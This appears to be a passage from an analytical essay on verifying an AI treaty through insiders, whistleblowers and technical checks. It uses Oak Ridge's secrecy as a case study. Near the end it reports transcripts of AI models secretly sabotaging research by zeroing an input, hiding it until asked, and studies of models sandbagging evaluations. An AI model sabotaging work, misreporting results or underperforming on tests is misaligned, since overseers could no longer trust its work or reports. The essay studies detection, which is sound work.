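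Neither summary describes the crews that would build the hidden sites, but the size of the program gives some idea. If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million leading AI chips went missing, those 300,000 or so chips would need 390 to 450 megawatts at the power figures above. The total stock of chips would be larger by the time of the deal. China could build three sites for 100,000 chips each, which would need few crews but big substations. It could also build 300 sites for 1,000 chips each, which satellites would probably miss, but each site would need an electrical connection and somebody to look after the chips.

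Most people working on an undeclared site, including most electricians and builders, could do their jobs without knowing its purpose. The officials in charge would know, as would whoever diverted the chips and the engineers who ran the training. If the site used the public grid, a utility manager might need a cover story for the large new load.

Builders would be harder to use as witnesses if they finished their work before the treaty. China would have to hide the chips before the deal took effect, so it would probably build at least some of the sites before then too. The crews would have done legal work for a customer who wanted privacy, and might have moved on years before anyone asked about it. A verifier would therefore want to interview former workers as well as current ones, and ask about buildings they finished before the treaty. An old invoice with an address on it would be enough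 to start an inspection.

Chips also wear out. One reader argued in the comments on the project's announcement that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert program that couldn't buy new ones. The five-year figure is only the reader's impression, and a program could keep spares. But if the program takes more than a decade, it would probably need replacements while both countries are tracking every new chip, and each delivery would involve another technician.

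A member of the project had written that 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't give much advantage under Plan A but might under a long pause, when a secret program could slowly overtake everyone else. The reader replied that they were less worried, and put the chance of spies uncovering a covert project at over 70% if governments had already dismantled the chip industry. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to a long pause, so a builder's report of a medium-sized site would matter more under it than under Plan A.

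The scenario puts a covert program's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because it would benefit from the agreement slowing the United States down even if it expected to lose the race. The objection is only partly right, because if China were caught, it could lose the agreement and the American slowdown that comes with it.

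### Sealed capsules on the seabed

Putting a cluster underwater would hide it from satellites almost completely once it was running. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model this way on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. They failed at about an eighth of the usual rate on land, which the company credited to the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of staff, who sometimes knock cables loose. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centers off Hainan.

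A cluster of the size Teague and colleagues studied would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, and no one has verified an underwater capsule with that much power. The work would go to specialists. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and the researchers assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables. On land, tens of thousands of firms can pour concrete and install air conditioning.

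An undersea data center would have fewer potential witnesses than one on land, but a verifier would know where to find them. It could ask every suitable shipyard and cable company about large orders, whereas there are too many concrete firms to ask them all. A shipyard's welders would also know that a hundred identical steel capsules weren't submarines. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions, so a verifier could check a crew member's account against the ship's track.

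Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the biggest obstacle. Workers in large clusters regularly have to unplug and reconnect network parts or clean dust off fibers, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. They cite the interruptions logged during Llama 3's training, which would come to about 47 a day on 100,000 chips. But software handled nearly all of the interruptions Meta logged, so the log is weaker evidence of the need for hands-on maintenance than it seems. Broken parts would still stay broken until a ship raised the capsule. A state could install many spares and accept a slower training run.

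A sealed underwater capsule has no technicians inside, so few people would see it while it was running. Shipyard and marine crews would see it during construction and whenever it came up for repair, and Teague and colleagues think a verifier would be most likely to discover it then. They conclude that a state would find it easier to build underground or to disguise a cluster as an ordinary industrial building.

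### Accomplices and cleared crews

Hiding a site from satellites can require more accomplices, as the seabed case suggests. An underground site would need tunnelers and people to haul away the rock. But disguising a site as an ordinary industrial building may add hardly anyone. Teague and colleagues point out that equipment for such a building can arrive in normal shipments, and that nobody would find its staff's movements strange. The claim that concealment creates witnesses therefore holds best for the most elaborate methods, which a sensible state would avoid.

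A state could also give the work to soldiers or to contractors with security clearances. It might not need a utility either. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. They rate human sources as usable within a year, but people on a military base would be much harder to reach than a civilian electrician.

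Outsiders can also misread such sites. An opinion piece, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that a huge guarded complex in Beijing could hide an AI data center. It concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and the complex may be a command center. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other structures. The people who installed the cooling could say whether the complex holds a data center, but they would probably be soldiers.

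Clearances don't stop every leak. Kokotajlo mentioned in the interview that the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project while allied with the United States. One of its spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had a clearance and approached Soviet intelligence unprompted. But Fuchs wanted to help the Soviet Union, and someone with that motive might go to a rival state instead of a treaty body.

Scher and colleagues give a reason to expect more volunteers under an AI treaty. States would probably sign a treaty as strict as the one they propose only if fear of AI was widespread, and some people who shared that fear would report violations. An army engineer who believed that a secret AI program could kill everyone would have a stronger motive to report it than someone guarding an ordinary military secret. But the engineer would have to know that the building was for AI, and the state would try to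 limit how many people knew.

Military crews also install equipment that they don't make, such as transformers, chillers and network switches. The state would not control a foreign supplier's records. A country that makes its own equipment could avoid this. The smallest sites would hardly need special crews, because an electrician, military or civilian, might connect a container of 100 chips in a day or two.

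## Insiders who see part of a breach without recognizing it

An army engineer who connects a hidden cluster to the grid may never learn what the building is for. States have hidden the purpose of the work from much larger workforces. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a well-documented example. The US Army built the town during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs. About 75,000 people lived there in 1945, and most of the workers did not know what the plants made until the United States used the bomb.

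Oak Ridge shows how a state can get skilled work out of people who don't know its purpose. Nobody there was breaking a treaty, so the case can't be used to estimate how often people report a breach.

### How the Army divided the work

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. The largest workforce at Oak Ridge, 22,000 people, ran the Y-12 plant. Its 1,152 machines, called calutrons, used magnets to separate uranium-235 from the other main kind of uranium.

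The plants were part of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an American government history, the project had two basic security rules. People could have classified information only if their job required it, and only as much as the job required. Managers put staff in small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army also split up blueprints, had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several companies so that nobody could easily guess what the materials were for.

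The calutron operators at Y-12 were mostly young women, many just out of high school. They turned knobs to keep a needle as high as possible without shutting the machine down, a job that only people with doctorates had done at the University of California. Ted Rockwell, who worked in a unit that dealt with problems at the plant, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *The Y-12 Plant* that nobody told the operators they were handling uranium. They heard that they were making "some sort of a catalyst" for the war. Gladys Owens, a former operator, came back in 2004 and told Ray Smith, the plant's historian, that she had never known what she was doing.

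Other workers had even less information. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a historian's website, quotes several of them from a 1947 radio program. Mary Anne Bufard held clean uniforms up to an instrument in the laundry and sent back any that made it click. She learned only after the bombing that the instrument was detecting radiation. Bill Ragan spent three years turning a valve whenever a needle reached 100.

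### What they guessed, and who knew

Manhattan Project workers noticed many odd things but usually drew the wrong conclusion. One man wanted to quit because no smoke ever came out of the two smokestacks he could see, and he doubted that the plant was doing war work. The stacks were air intakes. A railroad company that delivered 3,000 loaded cars a week was puzzled that they all left empty, and asked the Army to remember it when there was something to ship. The finished uranium left in a briefcase, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. One rumor held that Eleanor Roosevelt was building a model socialist town. Congressman Albert Engel demanded to inspect the project's sites after hearing rumors of extravagance and waste there. People explained what they saw with ideas they already had, and few had ever heard of an atomic bomb.

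Looking back six decades later, Wilcox, a chemist at Y-12, thought that 73,000 of Oak Ridge's 75,000 residents had no idea what was going on, though that total included children. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), top scientists and engineers generally knew that the goal was a bomb, while construction workers and junior staff did not.

Some people knew part of the truth. On Wilcox's first day, a company vice president told the new chemists that they would be working with uranium, then warned that they would be fired, and perhaps imprisoned, if they said the word again. They called it "Tuballoy" from then on. Even a senior employee like George Turner didn't know what the plant made, though he had to persuade unhappy workers that their jobs were important.

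### What would be different in an AI project

A party to an AI treaty could copy most of these methods. It could compartmentalize a training run and invent a harmless purpose for the run as a whole.

A party to an AI treaty couldn't hide what AI chips are for. In 1943, the government asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention uranium or atomic energy, and Smith notes that even the word "uranium" was classified at Oak Ridge. Today an electrician can look up the model number on a rack, so workers at a hidden cluster would have a good chance of recognizing an AI data center. They might still not recognize a breach, because an AI data center is legal if the party declares it and follows the rules. The Army had to hide the purpose of the work at Oak Ridge, whereas a party to a treaty might only have to hide a number or the data center's absence from a register.

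AI projects also have fewer narrow jobs like watching a calutron's needle. The calutron plant needed thousands of workers because they had to open and clean each machine every few days. Software does most of the routine work on a large cluster, and the remaining engineers often need a wide view of the system to fix difficult problems, as the loading delay on Solar Open showed.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had similar complaints. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that keeping researchers apart had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because nobody could "put two and two together". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought people worked better when they stuck to their own tasks. Szilard's figure is one critic's estimate, but a developer racing a rival would worry about losing even a few months.

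### Three reasons for missing a breach

An insider at an AI project might not recognize a breach because they don't know the rule, haven't seen the declaration, or see too small a part of the work.

**Not knowing the rule.** The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10^24 FLOP, but it has a separate cap of 10^23 for further training of existing models. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to continue training a published model using 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 500 chips about 12 days at the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3. The job would seem legal to an engineer who knew its exact size but had heard only of the 10^24 limit. Teaching people the rules would solve this problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends teaching researchers the rules and how to report a breach, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills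 to advance the most capable AI.

**Not seeing the declaration.** Suppose a party declares that a cluster only runs finished models for customers, but a network engineer there sees the company train small models every night, when fewer customers are online. The engineer knows the treaty well, including that training models this small needs no approval, so nothing looks wrong. The breach is that the party told the verifier there was no training at the site. To recognize it, the engineer would need to read one line of the declaration, not learn more about the treaty.

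**Seeing too small a part.** A lab wants to train a model with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the cap. It divides the run into three stages of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, each taking about 17 days on 1,000 chips, and declares them as three separate models. A different team of operators handles each stage. All of them know the cap, and the declaration describes each team's own job correctly. They would not realize that anything was wrong unless they knew that the second job continued the first.

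### How much recognition is worth

A simple model shows how much these gaps could matter. Let *a* be the chance that an insider has access to a sign of the breach, *r* the chance that this person recognizes it, and *s* the chance that they then report it. The chance that this person reports the breach is *a* × *r* × *s*. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − a·r·s)

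The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the bracketed terms for all insiders, each with their own *a*, *r* and *s*. The product is the chance that everyone stays silent.

The table assumes that everyone has access (*a* = 1) and that one in ten people who recognize a breach would report it (*s* = 0.1). All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI projects. The last column uses a different assumption about loyalty, explained below.

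| Insiders | Chance each recognizes the breach (*r*) | Chance of at least one report, if people act independently | The same, if loyalty or fear silences everyone half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers | 0.8 | 81% | 48% |
| 200 contractors | 0.005 | 10% | 9% |
| 200 contractors | 0.2 | 98% | 50% |

Twenty well-informed engineers are far more likely to produce a report than 200 contractors who barely understand what they see. The two groups would be equally likely to produce one if each contractor had about an 8% chance of recognizing the breach, and at 20% the contractors would be much more likely to. Baker and colleagues' list of employees with information about each breach covers only who has access, not who would recognize the breach, so a long list may be of very little use until somebody explains to those employees what to look for.

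Making people more alert also produces more mistaken reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. A treaty body that trained thousands of contractors would need enough staff to read their reports.

### When everyone stays silent together

The formula multiplies the insiders' chances together, which is correct only if each person decides independently whether to stay silent. At Oak Ridge, those decisions were strongly linked. The project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), says that people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and everyone in the town had heard the same appeals. Fear can also link insiders' decisions, because if one person sees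 a colleague go to prison, so do all the others.

The last column of the table shows the results if there is a 50% chance that the whole workforce is too loyal or too frightened to report anything. Otherwise, each person who recognizes the breach has a 20% chance of reporting it, so the average is still one in ten. The chance that at least one person reports the breach drops from 81% to 48% for the engineers, and from 98% to 50% for the better-informed contractors. Adding another thousand contractors from the same workforce wouldn't raise it above 50%.

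A few people with different loyalties could raise the chance that someone reports a breach. Suppose five technicians from a foreign supplier also work at the site, and their decisions don't depend on the mood of the local staff. If they are each as likely to recognize and report a breach as the engineers were in the independent case, that chance rises from 50% to about 67%. A treaty body might therefore learn more by protecting five foreign technicians than by recruiting hundreds more local informants.

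A single false explanation can also keep every insider from recognizing a breach, just as the story about a catalyst misled the calutron operators who believed it.

Loyal people also talk by accident, which the formula leaves out. Investigators on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, and most seem to have been inadvertent. Some warnings were false. In 1943, investigators traced sermons by several clergymen in the South about the devastating energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

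### Letting employees check the declaration

Baker and colleagues work out in detail how employees could check a declaration during their regular visits to the verifier. In the version that needs only an ordinary computer, a visit would go roughly like this:

1. The party loads the computer with the information that employees will check, such as training code and figures for how it divided its chips among projects. One of its representatives stays with the computer to prevent any other use.
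2. The verifier takes a hash of the files to check that the party has made the same claims elsewhere.
3. Relevant employees come to the verifier's building, all for the same length of time, so a long conversation doesn't identify a whistleblower.
4. Each employee reads the entries about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
5. The employee talks privately with the verifier, within limits that both sides have agreed, and can say that an entry is wrong without handing over any code or data.

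The seating in the fourth step assures the verifier that the employee has read the declaration, the party that the verifier hasn't read its secrets, and the employee that no manager is watching which entry they stop at.

The network engineer would benefit most from this. The declaration mentions only finished models, but the engineer sees training every night and would quickly notice the mismatch. The engineer continuing to train a published model would also notice the problem if the form printed the legal limit beside each job. The three teams of operators would find nothing wrong, because their entries are accurate as far as they know.

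Sending everyone would also be impractical. Baker and colleagues point out that the chip maker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so visits would mostly be for the most relevant staff. Those left out would probably include many contractors who saw only one odd thing.

### Putting the fragments together

A verifier can also ask people for small facts and work out for itself whether they point to a breach. In the three-stage example, it could ask the operators when their jobs started and ended, how many chips the jobs used, and which large files the jobs read and saved.

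The first team says its job saved a final checkpoint of 1,300 gigabytes on 18 March. The second team says its job started on 19 March and read a 1,300-gigabyte file before it had saved anything. Jobs often read a checkpoint when they restart after a failure, but a model trained from scratch has no checkpoint to read on the first day. The third team describes the same thing 17 days later. The verifier now has good reason to think that the three declared models are one model and that its total training compute is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It can confirm this by asking the lab for the hashes of those files. None of the operators has accused anyone or needs to know that there was a breach.

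According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves feared that stray phrases, names and places might reach a central spy network that could piece the project together in this way. A foreign physicist would have been very interested in the laundry worker's clicking instrument and the trains that left empty. A Treasury official could have added that the Army had borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver, which it used instead of copper to wind the calutrons' magnets.

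The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for questioning insiders, since it explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Combining the answers is more sensitive, because together they could also reveal how a lab trains its models. A treaty party would probably accept questions about dates, chip counts and file sizes more readily than questions about methods. Dates, counts and sizes are enough in this example, but detecting a subtler breach might take more.

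### Coached and hand-picked interviewees

A party that expects interviews could coach its staff on which facts to hide, but an operator who is told "never mention the file from 18 March" learns that the file is important. Coaching 200 contractors this way would raise their chance of recognizing the breach, perhaps from 0.005 to far above 0.2. A careful party would instead tell everyone never to discuss files, dates or chip counts with outsiders, as many companies already do. The treaty would therefore need to list the questions that staff are free to answer, so that refusing to answer them would look suspicious.

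A party breaching the treaty might hide it better by leaving its staff uninformed. A calutron operator could have sincerely told an inspector that the plant made a catalyst, and even a perfect lie detector would have found no lie. A verifier should therefore ask people what they did and saw before asking what they think it was for. The operator could have described the huge magnets and the high-voltage warning light without knowing their purpose.

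Written assurances share this weakness. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a scheme in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organization is doing no prohibited research. The scheme would be cheap but, by the paper's own account, ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Five operators from different parts of Y-12 could have signed, in good faith, a statement that the plant was doing no nuclear weapons work.

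Letting the party pick the interviewees is a bigger problem. Suppose 40 people worked on a run and 10 of them know a fact that contradicts the declaration. If the verifier chooses eight of the 40 at random, there is a 92% chance of including at least one of the 10. If the party chooses, it could leave out all 10 or send impostors who have learned a script.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking people's identities against their publications and social media, testing whether they know what someone in their job should know, and checking whether the number of staff is normal for that kind of work. They add that a member of a fake or incomplete group could reveal the deception. These checks should work best for researchers who publish. A contractor who lays cable has no publications, so the verifier would need payroll or building-access records to find out who was there.

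Who sits in on the interview also matters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. If that country ordered the breach, the researcher would not want its official in the room. The arrangement Baker and colleagues describe is better here because the party's representative can watch for misuse of the computer without learning what the employee reports.

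### Who has reported wrongdoing before

Past whistleblower cases are an obvious place to look for realistic values of the model's *r* and *s*. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The two definite outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a California utility.

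At least 90% of the 30 people knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This fits the idea that the people who report a breach are those who recognize it, and that junior staff who notice one odd fact seldom report it. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, so a verifier shouldn't rule out people who helped carry out a breach as sources.

But the sample can't provide values for *r* or *s*, because it contains only people who reported successfully and can't show how many others saw the same thing and kept quiet. Famous cases probably also favor senior people with a complete story. A contractor whose vague tip led nowhere, or who stayed anonymous, wouldn't be on the lists. Beri and Baker also cite an SEC figure that puts the share of insiders lower, at 62%. The sample is small, and 73% of the cases are American, though 20% come from intelligence agencies,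 where secrecy is much closer to that of a state AI project.

Under a treaty, insiders could report a violation too late. Most of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and in the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and has a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. But each stage of the split training run would be over in 17 days. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to somebody inside their own organization, which at a cheating lab might warn the managers responsible. Regular visits to the verifier would give staff an earlier chance to speak to somebody outside.

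Beri and Baker also found that at least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% feared retaliation. They recommend that an AI whistleblower office include an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An operator who wondered why a new job had read a 1,300-gigabyte file could ask the service before deciding whether to accuse anyone.

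## Violations that no human insider would see

An advice service can help an operator who has noticed something odd. Some breaches have no such operator, because everyone who knows about them is taking part willingly. In others nobody knows, either because AI agents did the work or because nobody ran the test that would have revealed the problem.

When the people who know about a breach are willing participants, a good whistleblower program might still produce a report, because a participant can fall out with a partner, get frightened or accept an offer of asylum. If no person knows about the breach, no amount of protection or money will produce a report, and the verifier needs another source of evidence.

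### Why a ban on research is so hard to check

Compute caps limit how much computation goes into training a model, but researchers keep finding algorithms that produce more capable models with the same amount. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap two years after a treaty began would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the first day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore also bans research likely to advance the most capable AI.

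Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, lists 28 ways to check such a ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but doesn't settle which research the ban should cover. Eight are meant to find covert projects, twelve to monitor declared organizations, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to stop dangerous models and know-how from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Both depend heavily on people who know about the project, and small projects have very few such people.

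Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, estimated how small a project could be. He listed 36 innovations used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then used the original papers to estimate how much computing the experiments behind each one took. About half needed no more than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips.

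Eight H100s could do 10^21 FLOP in under four days at the per-chip rate of Llama 3's training. The draft treaty requires a party to register chips only at twice that number, and to report a training run only at ten times that FLOP. Research on this scale would break the ban without contradicting any declaration, so an insider would have no false figure to notice.

Barnett's figures probably understate the compute researchers used, because papers rarely mention failed experiments. The list also omits innovations that closed labs never published. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, but some of these still needed many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a memory-saving method, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

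### Can small experiments find the ideas that matter?

Someone with eight chips might have a good idea and be unable to recognize it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), improvements that help at large scale can look modest in small tests, so researchers may have to use a lot of compute to recognize them. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post summarizing that research, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 91% of the efficiency gains when extrapolated to runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

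*How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* includes a commenter's objection that the study didn't really examine whether an improvement shows enough promise at small scale for a careful researcher to predict how it will grow. The improvement doesn't have to work equally well at small scale. Researchers found the transformer and two other major advances with only about 10^19 FLOP each, which would take one H100 about seven hours at the rate achieved in training Llama 3.

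Both could be right. A hidden researcher may find an important method on a few chips, but needs a much larger run to confirm it and build a powerful model with it. Scher suggests having inspectors or software check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This wouldn't reveal the original experiments, but it would make their results hard to use unless the party also had a large hidden cluster.

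Innovations have also been taking more computing. Barnett found that the FLOP used grew by a factor of about two and a half a year, leaving out innovations that took almost no computing. If that continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's whole cap for a training run. But the trend comes from labs with plenty of chips. Barnett expects that scarcity would push researchers towards experiments that need less computing and methods that suit small models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same possibility. A strict cap might therefore encourage the kind of research that is hardest to see.

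### One person, or a few who agree

Scher considers three kinds of violator. One is a covert state program with excellent security and perhaps its own secret data centers. Another is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great expertise but mostly obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group that has little money and carries on out of conviction. A company has employees and could have resident auditors. A state program also needs staff, though they may be as loyal as the workers at Oak Ridge were. A rogue academic may have no colleagues on the project.

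In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how much one person can now do when he let an AI agent try to improve nanochat, a program for training small language models. The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on eight H100s, as the blogger adlrocha reported in *Auto-research*. Some gains from one session didn't hold up in the next, and Karpathy called such results "fragile". An 11% cut in training time for a tiny model is also far from a dangerous breakthrough.

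Karpathy's work was legal and public. Under a research ban, the only human insider on the same project would have been the violator. Eight chips draw roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, so a utility worker would see nothing unusual.

If two or three people work together, any of them can still defect. Scher suggests that police could run sting operations, for instance by posing as someone willing to rent out chips, and that investigators with a warrant could look for notes, since researchers usually record their ideas and results. Cash rewards might also encourage defection. The American SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty leaves out rewards, which may be a mistake here, because a willing participant gives up more by talking than a bystander does.

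A lone researcher has no partner to report them but may still want credit. Scher thinks people who defy the ban for ideological reasons might publish their findings or organize events. Criminal penalties would deter many others. Scher informally guesses that 1% to 10% of the previous research effort would survive a ban. If 10,000 people do this work today, that would equal the work of 100 to 1,000 of them.

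### AI agents in place of staff

Automation could shrink a large project's staff to the size of a small one's. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP, an American policy think tank, found evidence for this claim, though with a lot of uncertainty. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

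In the previous section's model, 20 well-informed engineers had an 81% chance of producing at least one report. With five, the chance is 34%, and with two it is 15%. The remaining engineers may also understand less of what is going on. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a proposal discussed below, warns that as AI takes over research, employees could lose the ground-level knowledge they need to spot misconduct. If each of the five engineers were half as likely to recognize the breach, the chance of a report would fall to 18%.

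In these cases, a person still gave the agents their orders and could defect. But an agent can also do something that nobody ordered. In 2026, Anthropic published transcripts in which AI models secretly sabotaged AI research that they objected to. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced an essential input to an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only after researchers asked it directly. If an agent altered a safety test in this way, a lab could submit a false result to a treaty body without any employee knowing.

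Scher points out that a banned project currently needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI can do the research. A treaty that took effect after that point would lose many of the potential witnesses that this kind of verification relies on. The loss would be partly offset because monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### A copy that somebody kept

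A treaty might require a developer to delete a model that turned out to be too capable. The developer could easily show that it had deleted one copy, but no one could show that no others exist. A finished model is a file, and Solar Open's 102.6 billion parameters would take up about 205 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive.

Copying a model's weights uses almost no compute, so a power meter would not detect it. Developers also routinely make copies for backups and for their data centers around the world, so an engineer who saw one made before the developer promised to delete the model would have had no reason to remember it. After the promise, only the people who kept the copy would need to know about it, and all of them would be willing participants.

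If a foreign intelligence agency had stolen the file, the developer's staff could truthfully swear that they had deleted all their own copies. The thieves would know about the stolen copy, but they wouldn't work for the party the verifier is questioning. Scher doubts that corporate security can withstand a well-resourced state.

Nobody benefits from secretly keeping a model they should have deleted until they run it on chips. Scher suggests restricting monitored chips to an approved list of models, so that they could not run any other model, including an altered version of a deleted one. The chips would have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult with current hardware and software. The nearest precedent is copy protection for films and music, which Scher admits has a poor record. A small model could also run on ordinary consumer hardware, which verifiers would not be monitoring.

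### A capability that nobody tested

A developer might honestly declare all its results and still have a model that can do something the treaty forbids. Abilities are hard to predict, and Scher notes that testing can't currently set an upper limit on them. Suppose a lab tests a new model for help with biological weapons and finds little. The model may be very good at attacking power grids, but if nobody has tested it for that, there is no result for the lab to conceal or an employee to report.

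If a treaty forbids only a capability, a lab that doesn't test for it will have no witnesses to a violation, and a whistleblower program can't fix that. Treaty drafters can reduce the problem by also requiring labs to run a fixed list of tests before employees use a new model. Skipping a test would then be a violation, and the evaluation staff would know about it. The list will never include a danger that nobody has thought of, but tests by several independent groups might find more, since each would try different things.

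### A capability that the model hides

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a developer trained a model to do this, the engineers involved would be willing participants, and one of them could talk. But sandbagging might also arise by accident during training, or because the model pursues some goal of its own, and then no human would know.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, describes the most thorough public test of whether evaluators can catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and their better performance with the password proved that they had the ability. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.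 A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. In a further 80 hours, the team could also train the models on up to 16 example answers from a stronger model. This exposed the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still got three of the five wrong, slightly worse than chance.

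One method worked much better than these scores suggest. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct example from the test restored their full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the method was poor at identifying which models were sandbagging. That would matter less to a treaty verifier, who would mainly want to know what a model can do. The verifier could train every model briefly before the test and record the higher score.

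There are reasons for caution. Taylor and colleagues think models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. They used tests with clear right answers, and the ten models in their trial and final games are too few to estimate error rates reliably. A verifier would also need permission to train the developer's model, which is more access than METR had at Anthropic.

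Other researchers have borrowed a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who is guessing gets about 25 right, and gets 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Someone who scores 10 probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favored certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, so they scored roughly the same as if they had guessed. This pattern might be a warning sign, but according to the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a more sophisticated model could imitate both the score and the pattern of a weaker one.

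### Instruments that need no informant

For each of these breaches, the table lists the people who could still come forward and the check that seems most promising without their help.

| Breach | Who could still come forward | Most promising check without them |
|---|---|---|
| Banned research on a few chips | A partner, if there is one | Reviewing later large training runs for new methods |
| Banned research by AI agents | Whoever gave the orders, if anyone did | Monitoring what models are asked to do |
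| A kept copy of a model | Whoever kept or stole it | Restricting chips to approved models |
| An untested capability | Nobody | Independent tests |
| A capability the model hides | Engineers, only if they trained it to hide | Brief training before each test |

Most of these checks depend on knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device for this. A network tap would intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work. Other sensors would measure something like power use, as in the experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, to estimate the total compute that has to be accounted for. Verifiers could add some versions of these devices to existing chips, but the devices are unlikely to find eight unregistered chips in an office.

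**Code review.** Scher proposes that an AI system read all the code at high-risk organizations and report only possible violations, such as a program that contains a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would then never see the organizations' secrets, but they would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

**Monitoring of requests.** Software could also scan what people and agents ask AI models to do. Anthropic has already tried something similar for its own reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed safeguards against helping with frontier language-model development. According to the original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguards limited Claude's effectiveness on requests such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic later revised this first version.

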